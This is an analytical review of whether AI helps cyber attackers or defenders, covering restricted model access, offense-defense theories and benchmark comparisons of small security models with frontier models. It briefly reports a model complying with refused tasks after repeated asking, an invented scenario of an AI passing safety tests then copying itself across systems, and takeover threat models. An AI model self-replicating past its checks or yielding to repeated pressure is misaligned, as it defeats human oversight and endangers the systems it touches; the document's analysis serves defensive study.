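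AISLE builds its tools partly on other developers' models, so it would gain from wider access. Baloo also offers an analogy rather than measurements. But Axios's reporting supports part of her case. It says that at least one in five security incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that high prices and changing access rules keep most companies of that size from using the best US models consistently.

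Baloo herself gives the main reply, which is that skilled government hackers can already do most of what these models do. The worry is about the much larger group of people who can't, and for whom a capable model would replace years of training. Restrictions won't stop a determined expert, but they make attacks harder and slower for everyone else. Even restrictions that are easy to get around in any single case can be worth having, because an attacker who spends a week getting around an account ban isn't attacking anyone that week. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's related point about Zero Energy that a real attacker would also have to deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, and then with the target's security team.

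This friction is temporary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times and it complied. Once an open-weight model is good enough, restrictions on closed models do little against anyone who can run it. The value of those restrictions therefore depends largely on what defenders achieve before then, and a program that admits too few defenders wastes some of that time.

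Baloo's objection seems strongest for organizations that must protect software nobody else will fix, such as a hospital's own booking system or a small open-source project. It is weaker for a company that mainly runs standard products, because the makers of those products can search them for flaws. Neither Baloo nor Anthropic estimates how many attackers the restrictions deter or how many defenders they hold back, so weighing the two effects remains a matter of judgment. Tiered access is a reasonable attempt to improve the balance, but a small organization still needs someone who can apply for access and act on the results.

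### What the argument implies for narrow models

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. A small security model finds 60 of them, and a frontier model finds the same 60 and 25 more. If a company repairs everything the small model reports, an attacker with the frontier model can still find the 25 additional flaws, and may need only one. As open-weight models improve, more attackers will be able to find those 25.

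The small model is still worth running because it can check every code change cheaply, and the company can save the expensive model for its most important systems. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without Mythos could run existing models on their own code and would find plenty of vulnerabilities. A company with a long list of known flaws to repair may have more urgent needs than a better search tool.

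Only testing can show how many flaws require a stronger model to find. Anthropic's examples include a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the line of code containing the flaw five million times without detecting it. Those tests didn't use a small language model, so the example doesn't show that one would have missed the flaw.

Narrow models are likely to be behind in this kind of work for two reasons. First, developers often start from an open-weight model, as AISLE does for some of its tools, so they begin with the same lag as attackers who download one. Extra training on security data may make up some of the difference. Second, specialized training may not fully replace general ability. Mosk reports that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to find flaws; the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater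 autonomy. If that is generally how these skills arise, a narrow model can't make up the whole difference through security training. However, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which matters to a defender who has just lost access to Mythos 5.

The timing argument is much weaker outside software. A bank's fraud model doesn't search for the same thing as the fraudster. It learns from payment records that the fraudster lacks, and a fraudster with a more capable chatbot still wouldn't have them. AISI says that its lag estimate applies only to cyber capabilities. If someone built a narrow model that found flaws no frontier model could, the argument for giving defenders first access would apply to that model too, and its developer would have to decide whom to keep out.

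## The case that better models are not enough for defense

Advocates of narrow models and advocates of frontier models both assume that defenders can protect themselves if they get good enough tools in time. Two pairs of writers doubt this but recommend opposite policies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that some technologies favor attackers however good the defenders' models are, so governments must be able to restrict AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that institutions largely determine how much good or harm a model does. They want AI to spread widely and oppose most attempts to stop it.

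### One undefended threat

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. They treat Buterin's defensive accelerationism as a plan for a world much like today's, where governments regulate AI lightly and capable models eventually reach almost everyone. Their objection has four steps:

1. Some of the people who get these models will want to kill on a large scale.
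2. Threats of retaliation won't deter all of them. A suicide attacker has little to lose.
3. Defenders must therefore be able to block every weapon of mass destruction that such people could build.
4. At least one of these weapons, probably a biological one, will be much easier to build than to stop.

The third step is very demanding. If there were ten such weapons and defenders had an independent 95% chance of blocking each, they would have only about a 60% chance of blocking all ten. The requirement applies only to catastrophes, though. Incomplete protection against fraud, for example, is still valuable.

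Barnett and Scher accept that defensive technology could avert some risks. For example, monitoring DNA synthesis could make biological attacks harder at small cost. They also mention controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies, which would need much more government involvement than they expect under light regulation. But they think relying on defense alone would be reckless. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use it to halt frontier AI worldwide. They admit a halt would be hard to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

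They also want a halt because they expect people to lose control of advanced AI, probably with fatal results. Someone who accepts their argument about biological weapons but not this forecast could reasonably prefer a narrower restriction, such as limits on who can use models that help design pathogens.

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, turn the problem of the undefended threat into a "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over the world, the whole defense fails. This is true almost by definition. The hard part is to say which domains meet the condition, and they concede that this is unclear. Their attackers and defenders both use AI capable of a takeover, so their ratings, which they call speculative, are only loosely relevant to narrow models:

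| Threat | Balance today | What might help defenders | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favors attack | Faster detection, countermeasures made in many places | Whether detection can keep up with new pathogens |
| Cyber | Moderately favors attack | Mathematical verification, automatic patching | Whether verification scales and defenders adopt it |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favors attack | Tools that check claims | Whether truth tends to prevail |
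| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | AI advisers that detect manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical | Depends on context | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure | How fast defenders can respond to new weapons |
| Economic | Uncertain | Trustworthy AI in important industries | How much an attacker could gain illegally |

The ratings are opinions not based on measurements, and Barten acknowledges that AI helped write parts of the post. One of the post's arguments holds up well without the ratings. People who run a defensive AI have to obey the law, so they usually can't break into a stranger's server to stop an attack running there, while an attacker's AI can spread to any server it manages to hack. Defenders' lawful access to money, staff and the police might make up for this.

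Barten and Martin also explain that layers of imperfect defenses can work when an attack has many steps, because a later layer may catch what an earlier one missed. In their invented example, a company's AI passes its safety tests and starts copying itself onto other systems, but network monitoring detects the unusual traffic and people shut it down. If an attack needs only a few steps, defenders have fewer chances to interrupt it. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, which is a much weaker claim than Barnett and Scher need.

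### Designing a weapon and distributing a vaccine

Biology is the main example of a domain that favors attack. Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that even if public institutions have far more computing power than an attacker, using AI to design and release a biological weapon may be much easier than using it to produce a vaccine and get it to a population. A model could speed up the design of either, but the defender also has to test the vaccine, manufacture it in huge quantities and persuade people to take it. A better design model does little for those steps.

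Defenders may be at a disadvantage even in the design step. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper, raises the possibility that even a very capable protein model couldn't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, a head start for defenders is worth less in biology than in software, where they can use a stronger model to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit with a weaker one. The paper adds that defenders may lose their advantage as models approach the best possible performance in a field. The outcome then depends on whether the capability favors attack or defense.

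The evidence for an attacker's advantage is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Puri writes only that the weapon "may be" easier and does not estimate by how much.

The comparison with a vaccine also leaves out the attackers' bottleneck. As Puri points out, someone who has the molecular structure of a virus still needs a laboratory to make it. And it leaves out measures such as clean air and quarantine, which defenders can use without waiting for a vaccine because they work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet. The argument makes it plausible that some weapons are easier to make than their cures, but defenders may still be able to stop a weapon that has no quick cure.

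Puri's paper is mostly about small models that attackers can run on ordinary hardware. It finds that legitimate work, such as predicting protein structures, takes more computing power than the digital attacks it simulates, so a limit on computing power low enough to stop those attacks would also stop a lot of research. A halt on frontier AI wouldn't end misuse, because people would still have the small models they already have. Puri doesn't conclude that governments should restrict AI development in general.

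### How the balance changes as both sides invest

A domain that favors attack may stop doing so as attackers and defenders both invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software in which growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. On land, for example, a defender with few troops leaves gaps in the front line, but one with enough troops can fill them.

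A simplified software example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Expected usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
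|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | About 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | About 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools for both sides help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and help the defender after that. But if one flaw is enough to break in, the defender is hardly any safer until both sides find nearly all of them. These results assume that the two sides find flaws independently, which is too pessimistic because attackers and defenders with similar tools will tend to find the same ones. They also assume that defenders instantly repair the flaws they find, which is too optimistic.

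The pattern doesn't always hold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes Garfinkel and Dafoe's results as varying widely between military technologies, with missiles probably favoring offense. The pattern also depends on defenders investing, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. In the example above, if a company keeps finding 10% of its flaws while attackers go from finding 10% to finding 90%, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 81. The company never reaches the stage at which investment favors defense, even if its competitors do.

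*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which more defensive investment can weaken the defender's advantage. It compares what each side gains from a little more AI:

*R* = (∂*q*/∂*a*) / (−∂*q*/∂*d*),

where *q* is the level of insecurity, *a* is the attacker's investment in AI and *d* is the defender's. If *R* is below 1, an extra unit of defensive AI reduces insecurity by more than an extra unit of offensive AI raises it. Offensive AI works in two ways in this model. It makes attacks stronger, and it erodes the value of the defender's AI. At first there is no defensive AI to erode, so *R* can start below 1. As the defender invests more, the attacker gains more from eroding that investment, and *R* rises. A company that relies on an AI filter for all its email, for instance, gives attackers a good reason to learn how to get past it. But *R* only describes the balance at one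 level of investment. The eventual outcome also depends on costs and on how each side responds to the other.

The two models probably describe different kinds of defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe's account fits the repair of flaws, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and a defender can gradually run out of flaws to repair. *The Adversarial Discount* is closer to detection, since a detector can lose its value as attackers adapt. If so, spending more on narrow models could have more lasting benefits when the models find flaws that people then repair than when they recognize attacks.

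### Whether the balance ever changes much

History might show whether new technologies tend to give attackers a decisive advantage, but writers disagree about which side has had the advantage in the past. Barten and Martin think offense has often won because a defender has to protect many weak points and an attacker needs only one. Lohn (2025) writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that defense has historically had the advantage in military affairs generally.

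Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the balance between offense and defense has been fairly stable. Part of his evidence is the share of people who die in wars, which shows no clear long-run trend even though weapons have changed enormously. He explains that a country that invents a powerful weapon should expect its rivals to copy it, so it has a strong incentive to develop a defense against it. If AI follows this pattern, Barnett and Scher are wrong to expect a technology that defenders can't counter.

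Death rates are a poor measure of the balance, though. Theorists expect more wars when attack is easy but longer wars when defense is strong, and long wars can be very deadly. The First World War is the usual example. So the balance could change a great deal while the death rate stayed the same. Changes in who controls territory might be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, a concentration of power unlike anything in early human history. Lohn notes that people use the term "offense-defense balance" for several things, including relative spending, the extent of damage and the incentive to attack. He doubts that asking which side has the advantage is useful, since the goal is to help defenders either way.

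An average can also stay stable even if one side was helpless for short periods. Many societies disappeared because an enemy had a temporary advantage, and the defenses that others later developed did not help them. One version of this reply relies on the claim that the worst wars have become deadlier over the centuries. The evidence for that is weaker, because a few enormous wars dominate the figures and make it hard to tell a trend from chance.

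More importantly, Tabarrok's explanation covers only attackers who have something to protect. A state has to worry that a rival will copy its weapon, but a terrorist who expects to die doesn't. A hostile AI might not need clean air or food, so it could use weapons that threaten people but not itself. Tabarrok's argument is most reassuring about states and ordinary criminals, while Barnett and Scher worry most about terrorists and uncontrolled AI. History therefore gives little reason to expect AI to overwhelm every kind of defense, but it doesn't rule out the single exception that Barnett and Scher's argument requires.

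### Institutions and the spread of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be transformative as electricity was, over decades and with people remaining in control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to use the product well. A breakthrough can speed up the first step without speeding up the others much. Electric generators, for instance, brought factories few productivity gains for nearly 40 years, until owners reorganized their buildings and workers around electric power.

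One of their examples is a narrow model that Epic, a hospital software company, developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool depended partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to provide. A model trained to protect a water utility could easily go wrong in the same way if its training data contained clues that only appeared after someone had noticed the attack.

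Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defenses against misuse should be where attacks arrive. A language model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, because the difference depends on what the user does with it. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work regardless of which model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also support giving defenders powerful AI, and mention that Google used language models to improve its automated testing of open-source software. But they reject the idea that society can become much safer by keeping capable models from spreading.

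There are two main arguments against restricting these models. The first is that the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so restrictions would need extraordinary international cooperation. The second is that restrictions concentrate risk. If many products depend on one company's model, a single weakness affects all of them, much as computer worms spread rapidly through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

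Instead they recommend resilience, and some of their measures should be useful whatever happens with AI:

- early warning systems and mandatory reports of harmful incidents
- incentives for software developers and other defenders to adopt AI
- legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers

They also cautiously support releasing open models, though they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Barnett and Scher consider such releases a major danger. Both sides do see value in at least one defensive measure, screening for dangerous DNA sequences.

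Slow adoption of AI is less reassuring for defense than for other purposes. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because they have to follow regulations, train staff and avoid hurting patients. Criminals have none of these duties, so the same institutions that slow AI's disruptive effects may slow defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that criminals also need time to turn a model into a working scheme, but criminals can experiment much more freely because they can tolerate many failures.

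Puri gives another reason to doubt that defenders will keep up. Surveys find that organizations struggle to deal with threats from AI, often because they lack money or expertise, or because nothing requires them to act. Even a free model needs someone to connect it to the organization's systems and respond to its alerts at night.

### Backups and recovery

Even a well-run organization will suffer some successful attacks and some accidents with its own AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the US research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) calls these accidents "normal AI accidents". The phrase adapts the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that several small failures in a complex system can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the system's parts are also tightly connected, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

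Defensive software can become a common point of failure as easily as any other software. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Jackson uses the incident, which didn't involve AI, to show how one company's mistake can spread through its customers. A narrow model that thousands of utilities install for protection could pose the same risk.

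His recommendations are about what people can do when a system fails:

- Companies should include AI failures in their continuity plans, limit what AI agents can access and be able to disconnect from outside systems.
- Infrastructure operators should keep a way to run without AI, such as manual controls or separate communications, even though it costs money to maintain.
- Data centers should be able to shut down one harmful system without cutting off every other customer.
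- Local authorities should rehearse AI incidents, and check in advance that they have the legal power to order a shutdown.

Most of these measures work whether a criminal, a foreign state or a software error caused the damage. This matters because finding out who was responsible can take weeks.

Jackson also argues that countries with good recovery can outperform those with better AI. In his illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI late overtakes the leader because its incidents cost it 5% less. Recovery can matter more than having the best model, but only where AI causes a great deal of damage. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, incidents cost the leader 98 a year, and the latecomer starts five years later. The leader gains 2 a year and the latecomer about 7, so the latecomer catches up about two years after it starts. If incidents cost the leader only 20 a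 year, catching up takes 400 years.

Even then, organizations may spend too little on it. Jackson recalls a worry in the years after the September 11 attacks that companies would hesitate to protect themselves if a neighbor's weak security could still harm them. Better models don't remove this problem. Companies could try to solve it with common standards, or governments could use regulation, liability and insurance.

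### Evidence that would count against each view

A successful defense against one weapon wouldn't refute Barnett and Scher, because they claim only that at least one catastrophic technology will favor attackers. Changing their conclusion about misuse would require showing that defenders can afford an adequate response to every foreseeable catastrophic technology. They list the viability of defensive acceleration as an open research question, and parts of it can be tested now. Health agencies could run realistic exercises to measure how long they take to detect an unfamiliar pathogen and reduce its transmission, then compare this with how fast it would spread. Good results would weaken the best example of an attack-favoring domain, but they wouldn't reduce the worry about losing control of AI.

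Narayanan and Kapoor name the speed at which people adopt new AI applications as a key metric. It would count against their forecast of slow change if hospitals, courts and power companies handed over important decisions to AI within a year or two of a new model's release. They also state that their case against restricting models that find software flaws depends on such tools continuing to favor defenders. GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range after they wrote, but nobody was monitoring the network, so the result doesn't settle whether these tools still favor defenders. A lasting rise in successful attacks on organizations that patch quickly and monitor their networks would be much stronger evidence that they no longer do.

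Researchers could test the importance of institutions more directly by comparing organizations that have similar staff, budgets and backups but use different defensive models. If those with better models suffered far less harm, model quality would matter more than the skeptics believe. If the differences were small, and money spent on staff and recovery prevented more harm, the skeptics would be right that most organizations should spend on staff and recovery first.

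## Small specialized models against frontier models at finding software flaws

Several security companies have compared small and frontier models directly on software flaws, though most of them sell the tools they tested. The results depend heavily on which part of the work the models had to do. Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, divides it into stages:

- Scanning means choosing which parts of a program deserve close reading. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files.
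- Detection means seeing what is wrong with a given piece of code.
- Triage means separating real flaws from false alarms and judging how serious they are.
- Patching means repairing the flaw correctly.

Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, thinks that cheap models are already good enough for much of the detection work, and that the system around the model matters more than the model.

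### AISLE's test on isolated code

In April 2026, AISLE tested eight cheaper models on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. It gave them the function (a short block of code that does one job) containing each flaw, with some explanation of what the code did. Each model answered a single request, without tools or access to the rest of the program.

One flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, was 17 years old. A function copied login data from the network into a space of fixed size without checking that the data would fit. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with at least $25 for Mythos.

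The other flaw had been in OpenBSD, a related operating system, for 27 years. Its network code compares numbers that start again from zero after reaching a maximum, like a car's odometer, and for some pairs of numbers the comparison gives the wrong answer. Seeing why this is dangerous takes several steps of reasoning. Only GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion of its 120 billion parameters at a time, worked out all of them, and it proposed essentially the same repair that OpenBSD's developers had made. Kimi K2 got part of the way. Qwen3 32B, which had analyzed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, declared the OpenBSD code secure. As a group, the models did badly even though AISLE's request included a hint about numbers wrapping around.

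After AISLE published these results, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE then ran both versions of the function through its models. Six of them completed three runs on each version:

| Model | Correct on flawed code | Correct on repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
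| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The six models were right in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but in only 6 of 18 on the repaired code. Three reported a flaw every time, so their alarms gave no information about whether this function was safe. A program that labeled all code as vulnerable would also have passed the original FreeBSD test. Fort concedes that AISLE's wording probably encouraged the models to find something. He concludes that the surrounding system has to catch such errors, which is reasonable but leaves most of the triage undone.

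Small models did better at recognizing safe code in another of AISLE's tests. AISLE gave more than 25 models a short Java program that seems to let a user tamper with a database query but discards the user's input. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly classified the program as safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 didn't. But the larger GPT-OSS-120b also got it wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 got it right. AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, so many of the models that failed are old. The program also comes from a well-known collection that is almost certainly in large models' training data. The result is weak evidence that small models are better at triage, although it supports Fort's claim that no single model is best at every security task.

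AISLE's results are only indirect evidence about narrow models. None of the eight models tested was a security model, and some were large, including DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. AISLE showed that cheap general-purpose models can recognize some serious flaws once someone has pointed them to the right function.

### Semgrep's test without hints

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models on the same two flaws but gave them less help. Semgrep, which also sells tools for checking code, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were frontier models at the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source. Each model made eight attempts per file.

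In 80 attempts, the models named the right function as their main finding only three times, and never with a complete explanation. But Claude Opus 4.6 identified the faulty FreeBSD function in seven of eight attempts, after first reporting a different problem, and Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight. A reader who followed up everything in those answers, including the false leads, might have found the flaws.

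When Semgrep then gave the models only the faulty function, they did much better. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified part of the flaw in the FreeBSD code in every attempt, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six of eight. On the OpenBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus usually identified two of the three conditions behind the flaw, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in all eight attempts. Complete explanations were still rare. DeepSeek R1 gave one but then concluded that the code was safe.

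The two companies' results are compatible. Semgrep didn't test GPT-OSS-120b, the one model that fully explained the OpenBSD flaw for AISLE, and Semgrep's requests contained no hint about wraparound. In Semgrep's test, narrowing the search made a large difference to every kind of model except Gemini on OpenBSD. The test doesn't show that small models are worse, because the frontier models also failed on whole files.

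A defender who doesn't know where a flaw is can still narrow the search by having software split the whole program into pieces and send each one to a model. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes such a test with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that public models already have the abilities Anthropic showcased, but both of these models are large. AISLE has since reported that much cheaper models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, found the FreeBSD flaw when guided by its system, but it did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

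Splitting the program into functions makes triage harder because few functions are faulty. If one of a program's 10,000 functions is faulty and a model wrongly flags 5% of the others, someone has to check about 500 false alarms. AISLE's cheap models had a false alarm rate of 67% on the repaired FreeBSD function. That function is an unusually hard case because it closely resembles the faulty version. The rate on ordinary code is therefore probably lower, but it would have to be far lower to make such a search practical.

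### Many cheap passes

Fort, too, argues that cheap models allow wider coverage. They can also read the same code several times. If each pass has an independent chance *p* of finding a flaw, then *n* passes find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each pass has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw, ten passes find 89% of flaws. Ten passes with GPT-OSS-20b, at $0.11 per million tokens, cost $1.10 per million tokens of code, less than a twentieth of the price of one pass with Mythos.

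False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each pass wrongly flags 5% of sound functions, ten passes wrongly flag 40% of them. The defender can reduce this by ignoring any function that only one pass flagged:

| Rule | Flaws found | Sound functions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 20% | 5% |
| Ten passes, at least one alarm | 89% | 40% |
| Ten passes, at least two alarms | 62% | 9% |
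| Ten passes, at least three alarms | 32% | 1% |

Requiring two alarms looks like a good compromise. Compared with a single pass, it triples the share of flaws found and less than doubles the false alarms. Requiring three finds more of the flaws than a single pass and raises fewer false alarms.

These figures hold only if the passes are independent, which is the weak point of the argument. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finding each of half the flaws and no chance of finding the others. Its average is still 20% per pass, but ten passes find only about 50% of the flaws, and a thousand passes would find no more. A model is likely to miss a flaw on every pass if finding it requires reasoning the model can't do.

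In both companies' tests, models appeared to have blind spots. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts, even when given the right function. False alarms can be systematic too. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong about the repaired FreeBSD function in all nine of their runs, so counting alarms wouldn't have helped. The most common mistake was claiming that a certain length could be negative, which is impossible in that code.

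Using several different models is a better way to catch missed flaws than running one model more often, because the models may miss different flaws. When Semgrep had Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus search whole files, each did well on the files where the other did poorly. Running a frontier model more than once can also help. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of flaws Mythos found, and how it ranked them, varied by as much as 30% between runs. A company that runs Mythos only once may therefore miss flaws that a second run would find, but second runs are expensive.

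### Models trained for security

The models in these tests were general-purpose or trained for programming. Cisco, Microsoft and Google have since built models specifically for security. Almost all of the results below come from the developers:

| Model | Size | Task | Result | Comparison | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares-3B | 3 billion parameters | Name the files that contain a flaw | Score of 0.223 out of 1 | GPT-5.5: 0.221 to 0.229 | Cisco |
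| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with GPT-5.4 | 137 billion, 5 billion active (GPT-5.4 not included) | Trigger a known flaw | 86% to 96%, depending on the scoring rule | Mythos: about 83% | Microsoft |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Undisclosed | Trigger a known flaw | 86.2% | Higher than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Google |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Undisclosed | Repair a flaw | 47.2% | An unnamed frontier model: 47.8% | Collinear, an outside company |

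#### Cisco's Antares

*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues at Cisco, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether specialized training can make up for size. It describes three models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model receives a program's source code and a general description of one type of weakness. It can use up to 15 commands to search and read the files, then submits a list of suspects. This mainly tests scanning, the stage at which Semgrep's models did poorly.

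Cisco started from small general models made by IBM, which scored close to zero on this task. It first trained them on examples of security reasoning and code searches. Then it used reinforcement learning, in which the models attempted many complete searches and Cisco rewarded them mainly for naming the right files. The largest model's score rose to 0.198 after the first stage and to 0.223 after the second.

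The score is F1, which combines precision (*P*) with recall (*R*), another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Cisco averaged this score over 500 tasks from 290 real programs. Antares-3B did about as well as GPT-5.5 and better than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, which scored 0.186. The whole test cost less than $1 with Antares-3B, $12.50 with GLM-5.2 and $141 with GPT-5.5. Training mattered far more than size for this task, which is good evidence for the premise that a bounded task needs little general capability.

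But all of the scores are low. On average, about 70% of the files that Antares-3B named were wrong, and it missed almost 80% of the files it should have named. It scored 0.828 on programs smaller than 100 kilobytes, but less than 0.04 on the hardest quarter of the tasks, which were mostly large programs with scattered evidence. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Antares-3B on programs larger than 10 megabytes, which made up 223 of the 500 tasks. The small model's advantage is therefore greatest on small programs, which are also the easiest for a human to search.

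Extra searching is unlikely to solve this. When Vijay and colleagues let GPT-5.5 use 30 commands instead of 15, its score rose only slightly, and with 100 commands it fell sharply. They think the hard part is deciding where to look and when to stop.

Cisco's benchmark has a second part, in which the programs are already repaired and the right answer is that nothing is wrong. Vijay and colleagues didn't run it, but an outside developer, mattjoyce, ran it on Antares-1B. *antares-1b-GGUF*, on Hugging Face, reports that every usable version of the model named at least one suspect file in 96–99% of the repaired programs. On the first part, the developer measured an F1 of about 0.174, against Cisco's 0.209, and couldn't explain the difference. None of seven runs scored higher than 0.182.

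Cisco's training method probably explains the false alarms. Every program in the reinforcement learning stage contained a flaw, and the reward discouraged the models from reporting too early that there was none. Antares therefore learned where a flaw is likely to be, assuming that one exists. This helps an analyst who has read a public warning about a program and needs to know which files to check, but it is much less useful for deciding whether code is safe. Antares-1B flags about three files per search, so a company that used it to search for 100 types of weakness could get around 300 false alarms from a program with no flaws.

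Defenders also can't download the largest and best Antares model. Help Net Security's *Cisco’s open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper* (2026) reports that Cisco released the two smaller models in July and said the largest was coming, but the technical report, dated August, says Cisco is keeping it for internal use.

#### Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Microsoft combines a small model with a large one in a scanning system called MDASH. The small model, described in Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), is a specialized version of one of the company's coding models and can help discover, triage and patch flaws. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) write in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that it handles up to 90% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 handles the exceptionally hard ones. A Microsoft executive cited in Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model,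 agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) put the small model's share at roughly 95%. Microsoft says the combination costs half as much as MDASH's best earlier set of models.

Microsoft tested MDASH on CyberGym, a benchmark of about 1,500 known flaws in 188 software projects. The score rose from 88.4% to 95.95% when Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Axios reported this alongside scores of around 83% for Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which made Microsoft's lead seem large.

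Most of that lead comes from the scoring rule. In the usual version of CyberGym, the model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program by triggering that flaw. Microsoft's 95.95% also counts crashes caused by other flaws. In a clarification, Suleyman and Gallot give a score of 90.4% when at least one of several attempts must trigger the intended flaw, and 86.3% when the system must choose a single attempt. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic found that frontier models also reach 95% or more if any crash counts. Under comparable rules, Microsoft's system therefore seems about level with the frontier models, which would still be a good result at half the cost of its predecessor.

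CyberGym results also reveal little about how well a model scans for flaws. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* points out that the model already has a description of the flaw, so the test doesn't measure whether it could have discovered one. depthfirst, a security company that says it has built its own benchmark, adds that some failures come from errors in CyberGym, so a difference of a few percentage points near the top may mean little. Epoch AI likewise considers CyberGym scores close to their practical maximum.

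The more basic problem is that Microsoft reports CyberGym results only for the whole system. A frontier model handles the hardest cases in that system, and those may be the ones that separate a good system from a mediocre one. Microsoft did test the small model by itself on other benchmarks, but it published no frontier model's results alongside them. The evidence supports using a small model for most of the work, but it doesn't show how well a defender would do without the large one.

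#### Google's Gemini Flash Cyber

Google's model is less narrow than Cisco's. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* presents it as a variant of a general model that often comes close to the frontier. Google offers it only to approved defenders. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* gives its CyberGym score as 86.2%, and the limits of that benchmark apply here too. Google also reports a success rate of more than 70% on an internal test that, unlike CyberGym, requires the model to discover flaws, in code written in 20 programming languages.

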